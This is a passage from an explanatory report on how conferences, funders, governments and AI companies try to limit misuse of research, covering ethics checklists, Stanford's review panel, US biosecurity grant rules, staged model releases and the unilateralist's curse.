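- 281 checklists (15.5%) contradicted themselves, for instance by denying that the authors had used or created any data or code and then confirming that they had documented it. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of 6%, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

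Jinnath and Zhao analysed 223 explanations for a "no" on risks, about 12% of the papers, so most of the 53% apparently chose "not applicable". Some of them may have been right, since a paper on parsing medieval grammar, for example, has few risks to discuss. A "no" means only that the paper doesn't discuss risks, and its authors may still believe there are some. "Risks" includes bias as well as misuse.

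A "yes" doesn't prove much either. Some authors who answered "yes" pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations. Jinnath and Zhao didn't measure how common this was, but it means that fewer than 47% of the papers actually discussed risks. Authors who are in doubt could also say "yes" to improve their chances of acceptance. An earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions, which Jinnath and Zhao cite, found that papers with more "yes" answers to a previous checklist had higher acceptance rates, though that may only show that careful authors write better papers.

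Word count is a crude measure of an explanation's quality, because "We release no model or data" is short and perfectly clear. The contradictions are harder to excuse, because they suggest that a fair number of authors fill in the form quickly and don't reread it. Nobody seems to have made them correct it before publication. Jinnath and Zhao suggest disabling questions ruled out by earlier answers and refusing blank explanations. Both changes would tidy up the forms, but authors could still fill the explanation box with a few meaningless words. Their other suggestion, that reviewers look harder at papers that don't discuss risks, seems more likely to change what authors do.

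### The work is already finished

Researchers complete all these checks at the end of a project, after they have chosen the problem, collected the data and trained the model. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that reflection works best before researchers have made these decisions, and they favour an institutional review that starts early. Some funders now require such a review before they pay.

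In 2021, NeurIPS rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds. It did so because the authors couldn't realistically have made the necessary changes before the final deadline. If someone had raised the ethical concerns in the first month of the project, the paper might not have been rejected.

Rejection also doesn't keep a paper from the public, because NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint before or during review, and they can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Rejection still matters to people who need publications.

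### Do the checks build better habits?

Defenders reply that the checks are mainly meant to change what researchers do next time. A student who has to write about misuse for one paper may think of it when she chooses her next project. Luccioni and colleagues say the aim should be to establish norms, not to punish authors. As evidence that norms are spreading, they report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford started reviewing projects internally and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason.

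This is the best argument for the checks, and the Stanford case is especially relevant because the review that Bernstein and colleagues designed there begins early. An annual chore could be worth the effort if it leads a few large institutions to do something better. The evidence about individual researchers is less encouraging. Discussion of harms fell sharply as soon as NeurIPS stopped requiring a separate section, and about half of EMNLP's authors still didn't report discussing risks five years after the first statements. Norms can take longer than that to form, however. The survey by Kaffee and colleagues suggests that researchers do think about misuse when choosing an idea, though nobody knows whether the checklists contributed to that.

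The checks probably work best on careless researchers, and Nanayakkara and colleagues similarly suggest that impact statements could reduce negligence. An opportunist can write "malicious actors could misuse this method", tick the box and publish everything, but he can't later claim that he hadn't thought of the danger, because his statement is on record.

These studies count words, topics, flags and promises, and none of them measures an effect on later misuse. Nanayakkara and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the statements even changed the direction of anyone's research, and they recommend interviewing researchers to find out. Measuring an effect on misuse would be much harder, because someone would have to trace frauds and fake images back to particular papers, and most papers never lead to any.

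A more practical study could look at what authors release. Because reviewers flag papers inconsistently, many papers that went through ethics review closely resemble papers that didn't. Researchers could compare the two groups a year later to see whether authors whose papers were reviewed were more likely to withhold a risky dataset, restrict access to a model or move to a different problem.

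## Can funders make a check for misuse a condition of their money?

Funders can check a project for potential misuse before anyone has collected data or trained a model, while conferences see it when the work is finished. Researchers can also fill in a conference checklist carelessly and still publish, but a funder can withhold the money they need until they answer properly.

United States rules forbid the simplest plan, which would be to have universities' existing institutional review boards ask about misuse. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* quotes the federal regulation, under which a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Many AI projects never reach a board anyway, because boards usually don't count the study of an algorithm as research on people.

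There is a case for the exclusion. Review boards know about consent and medical risk, and if they could object to any distant effect, they could block a study of policing because they disliked the likely findings. But the exclusion also lets a board approve a dataset of faces labelled by ethnicity without asking how a police force might use it.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020 a group at Stanford set up a separate process to review research for risks to society. It began with an email in which the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that review boards considered risks to human subjects but not to human society, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who had unsuccessfully applied for a grant with her, developed a plan from her remark. Stanford's Institute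 for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which runs grant competitions for the university's researchers, agreed to withhold grant money until applicants had completed the review.

The process has five steps:

1. Applicants submit a statement of at least a page with their proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Then they explain what anyone in their field should do about those risks, and how their own design does it.
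2. The institute judges the proposals on merit as usual and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different discipline. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. Applicants never see the scores.
4. Everyone gets the comments. The panel clears some projects immediately and asks the other applicants to respond, by email or in a meeting, for as many rounds as it takes.
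5. The panel sends the institute a recommendation, and the institute makes the final decision and releases the money.

The first panel had members from nine departments, including anthropology, computer science, history and medicine. They commented anonymously in the first round because they were criticising their own colleagues. They could recommend against funding a project, but only as a last resort.

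The designers added the second half of the statement because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely. Others wrote about the wrong danger, for example by explaining how they would keep a robotic device from injuring its testers in the laboratory, which is a question for the review board.

The panel sometimes got researchers to change a design while changes were still easy to make. One team wanted to build AI tutors, and the panel asked what would stop schools from using them to replace teachers. The team agreed to design the system for use with a teacher in the room.

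Misuse was harder to deal with. Another team proposed AI models to analyse remote-sensing data, such as satellite images, for environmental purposes. It recognised that an authoritarian state could use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states could already collect the data to train their own, so its project would add little risk. It also promised to work only on sustainability. The panel replied that naming a malicious use doesn't prevent it, and that the team was merely assuming that abusers would prefer other data. The promise doesn't help much either, because it doesn't bind other people who might misuse the models.

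### Results of the first year

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects (29%) to respond to its comments, and three of those ten went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41.

The Stanford team then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Bernstein told the university that he had expected complaints about red tape.

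About 13 of the 23 people who answered the survey (58%) felt that the process had influenced them. The panel had asked only ten seed projects to respond, so at least three of the 13 felt this influence without being asked to respond. For them, writing the statement or reading the comments was apparently enough. The share for all 35 projects could be anywhere from 37% to 71%, depending on how many of the 12 people who didn't answer the survey also felt influenced.

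However, this evidence is self-reported, and a researcher can sincerely feel influenced without changing anything that matters. The panel had also just supported every project in the survey, and researchers who hope to apply to the same institute again have a reason to be polite about its procedures. The team reduced this problem somewhat by having outsiders conduct follow-up interviews.

Nobody had recorded the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had chosen this grant programme because it included the review. The study had no comparison group of similar researchers funded without a review. The team didn't measure the effect on later harm, which would have been impossible after one year. Since every project passed, the results don't show whether the panel would stop a bad one.

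A funder could get better evidence by sending a random half of its successful applicants through the review. Two years later, it could compare what the two halves had released and with what restrictions.

### Lessons from 160 proposals

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024) described the experience in a response to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that had asked for advice on ethics in research.

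Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of the institute's projects, making it the second most common risk after bias, at 80%. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors who discussed their work's effects on society mentioned malicious users only 14% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Stanford's includes risks that the panel raised. The panel's involvement is also the most likely reason for the gap, since outside readers notice risks that authors miss.

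The panel found it more useful to ask where people would use a technology than whether it was dangerous in general. For instance, one team wanted to build an AI tool for diagnosing certain cancers. The tool might be harmless in a hospital, but reviewers were concerned that insurance companies could use it to deny claims.

One Stanford project, which aimed to predict how toxic new chemicals would be, closely resembled the drug-discovery software at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. While writing their statement for the review, the researchers realised from an example in the template that somebody could use the tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel encouraged them to do more. The review had raised the question early enough, but after consulting federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, the researchers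 concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the panel, which started to develop its own.

Stanford HAI advised the NSF to build on its existing application and review process. Applicants must already describe the "broader impacts" of their work, meaning its benefits to society, and they could describe possible harms in the same place. The agency could add one or two suitable experts to its existing panels, which would probably take less time than setting up a separate review. This sounds practical, but grant panels usually decide without going back to the applicants, so the kind of exchange that got the tutoring team to change its design might be lost.

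Finding reviewers is probably a bigger obstacle to doing this on a larger scale than money. The Stanford proposals averaged about $420,000. If a review takes 12 hours of professors' time at $150 an hour, it costs $1,800, or less than half a percent of the grant. But David Magnus, one of the designers, pointed out that reviewing 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 4,000. At 12 hours each, 4,000 reviews would keep about 27 people busy full-time for a year, and few people understand both machine learning and how a secret police force works. A large agency would therefore need a quick way to choose which projects should go to a panel.

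The Stanford model also relies on goodwill, which suits careless researchers better than opportunistic ones. Margaret Levi, another of the designers, calls it "more of a collaborative than a compliance model". The designers listed the option of requiring formal commitments from researchers but didn't adopt it.

### Binding rules in biology

Biology has stricter rules, but they cover a much narrower set of dangers. The U.S. Government's policy of 20 July 2026 bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is research that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread more easily or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society.

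Before applying for a federal grant in the life sciences, the lead researcher must decide whether the project meets the definition and attest to the answer in writing. If the project might meet it, the researcher weighs the risks and benefits with a committee of at least five specialists at the institution. If the agency is interested in the proposal, they also write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from meeting the definition. A single national body then reviews the case, within 90 days if practicable, and makes a recommendation to the agency. The policy calls this body independent, although the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it.

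The researcher also has to keep checking as the work goes on, because an early review can't catch a danger that only appears in the results, as happened with the Australian mousepox virus. Anyone whose project unexpectedly turns into prohibited research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

Researchers who break the rules can immediately lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life science money for up to five years. The government may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's too, which gives universities a reason to take the rules seriously. It can also punish researchers who fail to recognise that their work has become dangerous, whereas the Stanford review has no penalty for carelessness.

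How much this deters a dishonest researcher depends on the chance of getting caught. Each year the review body may audit up to 25% of the attestations in which researchers said the rules didn't apply to them, but the policy sets no minimum. Suppose a researcher gets $500,000 a year from the government, and an audit has an even chance of exposing a false statement. A five-year ban would cost $2.5 million, so with a 25% chance of an audit the expected loss is $312,500. If the body audits only 1% of the attestations, the expected loss falls to $12,500, and a valuable project may well be worth that.

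There is no evidence yet on how well the policy works. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. Projects that officials had already flagged as possibly dangerous were to stay paused until the new system was ready, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A pause may be reasonable for a dangerous experiment, but it also delays any project that turns out to be harmless.

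SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that scientists were divided over the policy, and that even some who wanted tighter rules feared its vague wording would make it less clear which studies the government will support. This uncertainty comes from replacing a list of agents with a judgement about risk. Researchers can check a list quickly, but it doesn't cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

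### A condition on what grantees buy

On 5 November 2026 the White House attached another condition to federal life science money. Researchers who receive it will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify who their customers are, screen orders for dangerous sequences and report suspicious ones. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the rules take full effect in October 2027, with penalties similar to those in the July policy.

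*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that chemists built a poliovirus from scratch in 2002, and that by the middle of that decade companies had developed software that suppliers could voluntarily use to screen nucleic acid orders. In 2024 the US government required grant recipients to buy from suppliers that screen, but it relied mainly on the suppliers' own word that they did so. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will now set standards and test the screening systems.

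This approach has a big advantage over asking researchers about misuse because the supplier does the checking, so a biologist doesn't have to foresee anything or be honest about her motives. An auditor can also see from an invoice whether she complied.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of a story in *Science*, gives three American experts' views on the new US policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but found some of its wording vague and expected a lot of extra work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that screening is one tool among many and that the policy applies only in the United States. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help in any pandemic,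 natural or not.

### Should the rules cover computational work?

The July policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy puts duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models or design software. A federally funded group could therefore train a model that designs parts of viruses and publish the weights, and neither policy would require it to consider misuse.

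The main argument for the exemption is that a design on a computer can't infect anybody until a laboratory makes it. A federally funded scientist who wants to make it comes under the July policy and has to order the DNA from a certified supplier. These checks apply when the danger becomes physical, whichever model produced the design.

A sensible ban would also be hard to write. The same model might help one group anticipate how a virus will mutate, so that a vaccine is ready in time, and help another make the virus more dangerous. Officials can ask what an experiment is meant to achieve, but people may use the same model for many different purposes. The Trump administration also wants more AI in science, including biotechnology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes this as a priority of the administration's Genesis Mission.

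Critics can reply that a model file is much easier to copy than a virus. The person who makes the organism may not be the scientist who got the grant, and may work in another country or without federal money. By the time somebody orders the DNA, the grant that paid for the model may have ended years earlier.

Screening of DNA orders may also be weakest against new sequences designed by AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that current tools might not detect some of them. NIST is supposed to improve the tools, but until it does, screening is a poor reason to ignore the AI models themselves.

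The exemption also leaves out the people whom grant conditions could reach most easily. Universities make most biological AI models, usually without documented safeguards, and professors depend on grants much more than large AI companies do.

The exemption also fits poorly with the rest of the July policy. The policy requires researchers who assess an experiment to consider "informational" risks, and the serious consequences it lists can include an "information hazard", roughly knowledge that is dangerous in itself. A published model that designs dangerous agents seems a clear example.

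The arguments for the exemption support allowing computational research, but they are poor reasons not to ask applicants about it. An agency could ask whether their model is meant to design or alter pathogens, and whom they will give it to. Most would answer "no" to the first question in a minute. If one in ten of the models in Epoch AI's database needed closer review, that would be only about three times the work Stanford's panel handled in its first year. Identifying those models would be difficult, since the makers of the toxicity software would probably have answered "no".

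For now, the White House will convene officials from several agencies to monitor AI in biology. This may lead to new rules, but the policy requires a review only every four years, and AI can change a lot in that time. Both policies concern the life sciences, so neither covers a grant for face recognition, voice cloning or tracking people across cameras.

### Work that no public grant pays for

Conditions on public grants have little effect on companies that have never applied for one, and companies make most of the notable AI models. According to a footnote in the July policy, stopping dangerous gain-of-function research by all US entities would require further legislation, and officials are to explore rules for privately funded work.

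The July policy does apply to some privately funded research. A university that takes federal life science funding must report potentially dangerous projects to the government once a year, even when someone else pays for them. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though refusing could count against them if they later apply for federal money.

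The November policy has the same limit, but it may still lead to wider screening, because a company that has to screen orders from federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone's. ARI, an advocacy group, made this argument in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) for putting the condition on all federal research money that pays for synthetic DNA. NTI is more doubtful, because a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut those that do. In June 2026, scientists and technology executives, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, called on lawmakers to make screening mandatory. Members of both parties have introduced bills on screening, and NTI wants Congress to combine two of them into a law that covers all suppliers.

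Suppliers' screening records should eventually show who is right about the market. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If suppliers get close to those figures without a law, the funding condition will have worked better than NTI expects. Few other remedies for misuse have targets specific enough to check in this way.

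The largest AI companies have only a voluntary agreement. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House's accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to set minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

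Setting these dates is still better than promising an audit with no deadline. In January, everyone will be able to see which companies have hired an auditor, and because all six have the same deadlines, none falls behind its main rivals by complying. But a company can keep this promise just by signing a contract with an auditor. The audit could be shallow, or take so long that the model is out of date by the time it ends. The accord also has no penalty like the five-year ban that a biologist faces.

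An audit of a finished model also comes too late to influence which projects a company starts. The nearest equivalent to a grant condition inside a company would be to withhold computing power or staff until someone has considered misuse. In 2021, the Stanford team suggested withholding permission to hire in a similar way. A safety team could do the checking, provided managers let it delay a project they want.

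### What a funder can do

A funder can influence a project at several points, starting with the wording of its call for proposals. There is little evidence on how well this works at any of them, and the binding rules are too new to have produced any results.

| Lever | Example | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | Ask for crowd counts instead of tracking | Very little money, though a narrow call may exclude useful ideas | Ethics advisers have changed the wording of calls at DARPA, but nobody has measured an effect on misuse |
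| Review before payment | Stanford's panel | At least two readers for each proposal, and some delay | 58% of surveyed researchers felt an influence, with no comparison group |
| Conditions on the grant | Buy DNA only from certified suppliers, or keep a dataset on the university's own servers | Higher costs for suppliers and grantees, and a safer design may need extra money | Compliance is easy to check, but the DNA rules take full effect only in October 2027 |
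| Monitoring | Annual reports and random audits | Auditors' time and more paperwork, mostly for harmless projects | No results yet from the July policy, and its effect will depend on how many audits take place |
| Sanctions | Loss of funding and a ban of up to five years | Honest mistakes can end careers, and a whole institution may suffer for one person's violation | No results yet from the July policy, and no force against people who don't need the money |

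## When should results be withheld or shared only with some people?

Funding conditions and ethics reviews can't catch every danger in advance, so some researchers will produce results that could help someone do harm. They then have to decide what to release, when, and to whom.

### From full publication to not doing the work

Researchers have several options between publishing everything and telling nobody, and they can combine them. A group might publish its paper now, release its code in six months, and let other researchers use its dataset only on the university's computers.

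| Choice | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Misuse in the meantime, unless somebody else publishes first | Honest users wait, and a rival may get the credit |
| Leaving out details | Misuse by people who can't work out the missing part | Other researchers can't fully check the result or build on it |
| Warning those affected first | Attacks before a defence is ready | More people know the secret, and a slow recipient can hold up publication |
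| Structured access | Misuse that the operator can recognise and block | Running costs, wrongly refused requests and dependence on a gatekeeper |
| Not doing the work | Any misuse of the result, even after a theft or leak | All the benefits, though somebody else may do the work anyway |

Delaying a release postpones harm, but it reduces later harm only if somebody uses the time to prepare. If a group holds back a voice-cloning tool for a year, banks could use that year to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. If they do nothing, the fraud starts a year later.

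Warning people first works well when it is clear whom to warn. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, the company had told HAWK's designers in June and agreed on the timing of publication with them. HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours after the announcement, before any working system depended on it. The maker of a voice-cloning tool has no obvious person to warn, because everyone with a telephone is at risk.

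Structured access can restrict what people do with a model or who may use it. For example, Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers could filter requests and check customers against lists of known scammers. But filters make mistakes. In 2023, OpenAI's image generator blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Without structured access, people can remove the filter, which took very little effort in early versions of Stable Diffusion.

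Not doing the work is the only choice that leaves nothing to steal, but researchers have to make that choice before they know what they would find. It makes much more sense for a project like DeepNude, which had almost no legitimate use, than for a model that might lead to a new antibiotic.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the weights of its larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It planned to release the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public.

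Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how two master's students at Brown University responded by building and publishing their own version. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same and that withholding the weights was therefore futile. One of them objected that software researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several months.

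Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that models like its own weren't dangerous. When his team published one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this was a reason for openness, because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse. A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to generate fake news, so that people could study the threat and learn to detect it. For some months, researchers had to email the team to get the weights of the largest version, and then the team published those too.

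OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2 until November 2019. The next year it moved to structured access, offering the model's successor, GPT-3, only through its own service.

The students had shown that skilled people could copy GPT-2 after OpenAI had explained it, but not that a typical fraudster could. Once the students published their copy, though, fraudsters could use it without that skill. Nobody knows how much misuse the delay prevented, if any. GPT-2 was also weak by later standards, so its release is poor evidence about what would happen with a stronger model.

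### When publication helps the defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe note that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their arguments from computer security, and ask whether those arguments apply to AI. They compare how much publishing research helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

A publication helps attackers most when they can apply the result but wouldn't have found it otherwise. Within a release, a new idea mainly helps experts who had almost reached it on their own, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and the model's weights help people who couldn't afford to train it.

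Defenders may also have known already. If not, publication can alert them and get more people working on a solution. But this only helps if a solution exists and people will adopt it without too much expense or effort.

Software flaws meet nearly all these criteria. Programmers can often write a patch (a correction to the program) within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. Automatic updates then deliver it to millions of computers. Criminals may well find the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

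People who misuse AI often exploit human habits that no software update can change. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, which is a useful habit. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it could mean monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector, which is a reason not to publish it.

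Whether publication reduces attacks depends on how soon a defence follows and how well it works. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose criminals already exploit a software flaw 20 times a month, and publication raises this to 60. If the vendor takes a month to fix the flaw, there are 60 attacks in total, compared with 240 if everybody had kept quiet and the flaw had lasted a year. Now suppose publishing a voice-cloning method also raises attacks from 20 to 60 a month, but a defence takes a year to prepare and stops only a quarter of them. There are then 720 attacks in the first year instead of 240, and 45 a month after that instead of 20.

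Some physical and biological weaknesses are harder to fix than others. A vaccine can make it worthwhile to publish research on a virus, but there is still none for HIV. In 2003 a computer security researcher, following the customs of a field where fixes are easy, published a weakness in the master-key systems that many hotels and offices use. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

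Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security and deliberately left out the other benefits of publishing science, so a paper could make misuse somewhat worse and still be well worth publishing. They also note that large technology companies may discover an attack before criminals do, which would reduce both how much publishing helps defenders and the need to alert them.

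They would exclude the common argument that another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This addresses the problem of two laboratories each using the other as an excuse to publish, but a group that follows the advice while its rivals don't may give up the credit and prevent very little harm.

### Ten groups and one mistake

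Even if every group wants to do the right thing, the one most optimistic about sharing a result decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose ten groups have the same dangerous model and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that a given group gets it right is 90%, so the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That leaves a 65% chance that at least one group releases the model. In general, with *N* groups that each have a probability *p* of making the mistake:

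chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The risk falls quickly if a group can't act on its own judgement alone:

| Number of groups | Any one can release | At least two must agree | A majority must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% | Almost 0% |

These figures apply only if the groups make mistakes independently. But groups that read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues will tend to make the same mistakes. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a release would be 10% however many groups there were, and a vote wouldn't reduce it.

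In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong. But the magazine's decision alone was enough to override the restraint of all four governments, although nobody in this example was selfish or even biased towards publishing.

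The curse can also work in the opposite direction. If ten reviewers can each veto a safe and useful release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. A review panel that gives every member a veto will therefore release too little rather than too much.

### Deferring to a shared judgement

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. A natural first step is for the groups to pool what they know and try to agree. But they may not know who else has the result, and they may be worried about sharing the details at all.

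A group can also correct for the curse on its own. If it thinks a release is worthwhile, it should ask why nobody else with the same result has published, and consider that it may be the most optimistic group. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a group acting alone should proceed whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. If four groups could act, each should proceed only when its estimate exceeds one standard deviation of the typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, therefore argues that the curse does not apply to every kind of agent.

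Finally, groups can keep their own opinions but follow a law, an institution's decision or a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research (which combines genetic material from different sources) until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines for resuming the work.

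A vote protects against a mistaken group only if that group accepts the result. Suppose nine of the ten groups defer to a majority and the other ignores it. The chance of a wrongful release is then about 10%, far lower than 65%. If three groups ignore the vote, the chance is 27%, and if five do, it is 41%. But a group that ignores the vote is probably not typical. If one such group has a 50% chance of misjudging the danger, it alone raises the risk to 50%.

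The groups that defer to the vote also lose out, since the one that ignores it can publish first and take the credit or the customers. The same pressure makes teams cut back on safety in the race model. Bostrom and colleagues discuss five nations that could each carry out a project to cool the climate, one of which wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Excluding that nation from the vote seems fair and might encourage it to cooperate, but wouldn't stop the project. To stop it, the others would need to control something that nation wants, such as access to their data or markets.

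Another objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most people with access to those documents would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that a fair vote might include the public as well as insiders. They also concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, because other pressures made people too obedient. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

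The case for deferring to others is strongest when a release can't be undone, as with open weights or a dataset that people will copy. It is much weaker when an insider wants to expose wrongdoing, because the people she would defer to may want to hide it.

### Restricting the most dangerous pathogen data

Biologists have proposed making shared judgements about data. More than 100 researchers at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference endorsed controls on data to keep people from using AI for purposes such as developing biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such controls could work.

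One framework divides biological data into five levels, according to how much the data would likely help an AI model learn something dangerous. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The higher levels cover certain data on viruses, and the controls get stricter as the pandemic risk rises.

For the most sensitive data, they recommend trusted research environments, where approved scientists send their code to a secure computer that holds the data. The scientists never download the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study health records this way. Training a large AI model would need far more computing power than those studies, and if the model was trained on the most hazardous data, the operator would also have to keep its weights inside the secure environment.

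Controlling the data would make it harder for others to restore what a developer had filtered out of an open model. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this could make it safer to publish models openly, so restricting a small amount of data might allow more openness elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that the data matters. The filtered versions of Evo 2 and ESM3 did worse on tasks involving viruses, and further training on the missing kind of data improved Evo 2. However, Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary. They assume that data on how viruses behave is especially important, but some models make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from data that remains open, the levels will need revising.

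The proposal mainly covers new data, because data that is already public can't be withdrawn. It is also vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, since a single laboratory or foreign database can undo everyone else's caution by publishing a restricted dataset. This is a reason to keep the restricted category small, as more countries are likely to agree on a short list.

Honest scientists would have to prove who they are, wait for approval and work on somebody else's computer. Bloomfield and colleagues want to lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, when quick sharing can save many lives. That is sensible, but copies of the data will remain after the outbreak ends.

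### Cryptography that AI has weakened

In late 2026, AI companies published one set of discoveries about cryptography and withheld another. A large quantum computer could break much of the cryptography that protects the internet, so governments want everyone to move to new "post-quantum" systems. Some of the new standards rely on the mathematics of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results found by an internal version of Claude. One described a new quantum attack, and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. The company had shown the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack doesn't threaten the current American standards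 in practice, because it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. The group expects researchers to improve the attack and advises organisations to keep moving to the new systems.

Even this short delay gave rumours time to spread. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that they circulated for two weeks before publication and included false claims that AI had broken RSA, a widely used older system. But because the cryptographers had already studied the results, they could publish their assessment on the same day as the papers.

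Two days later, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum systems. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. Its chief technology officer wouldn't name the affected algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

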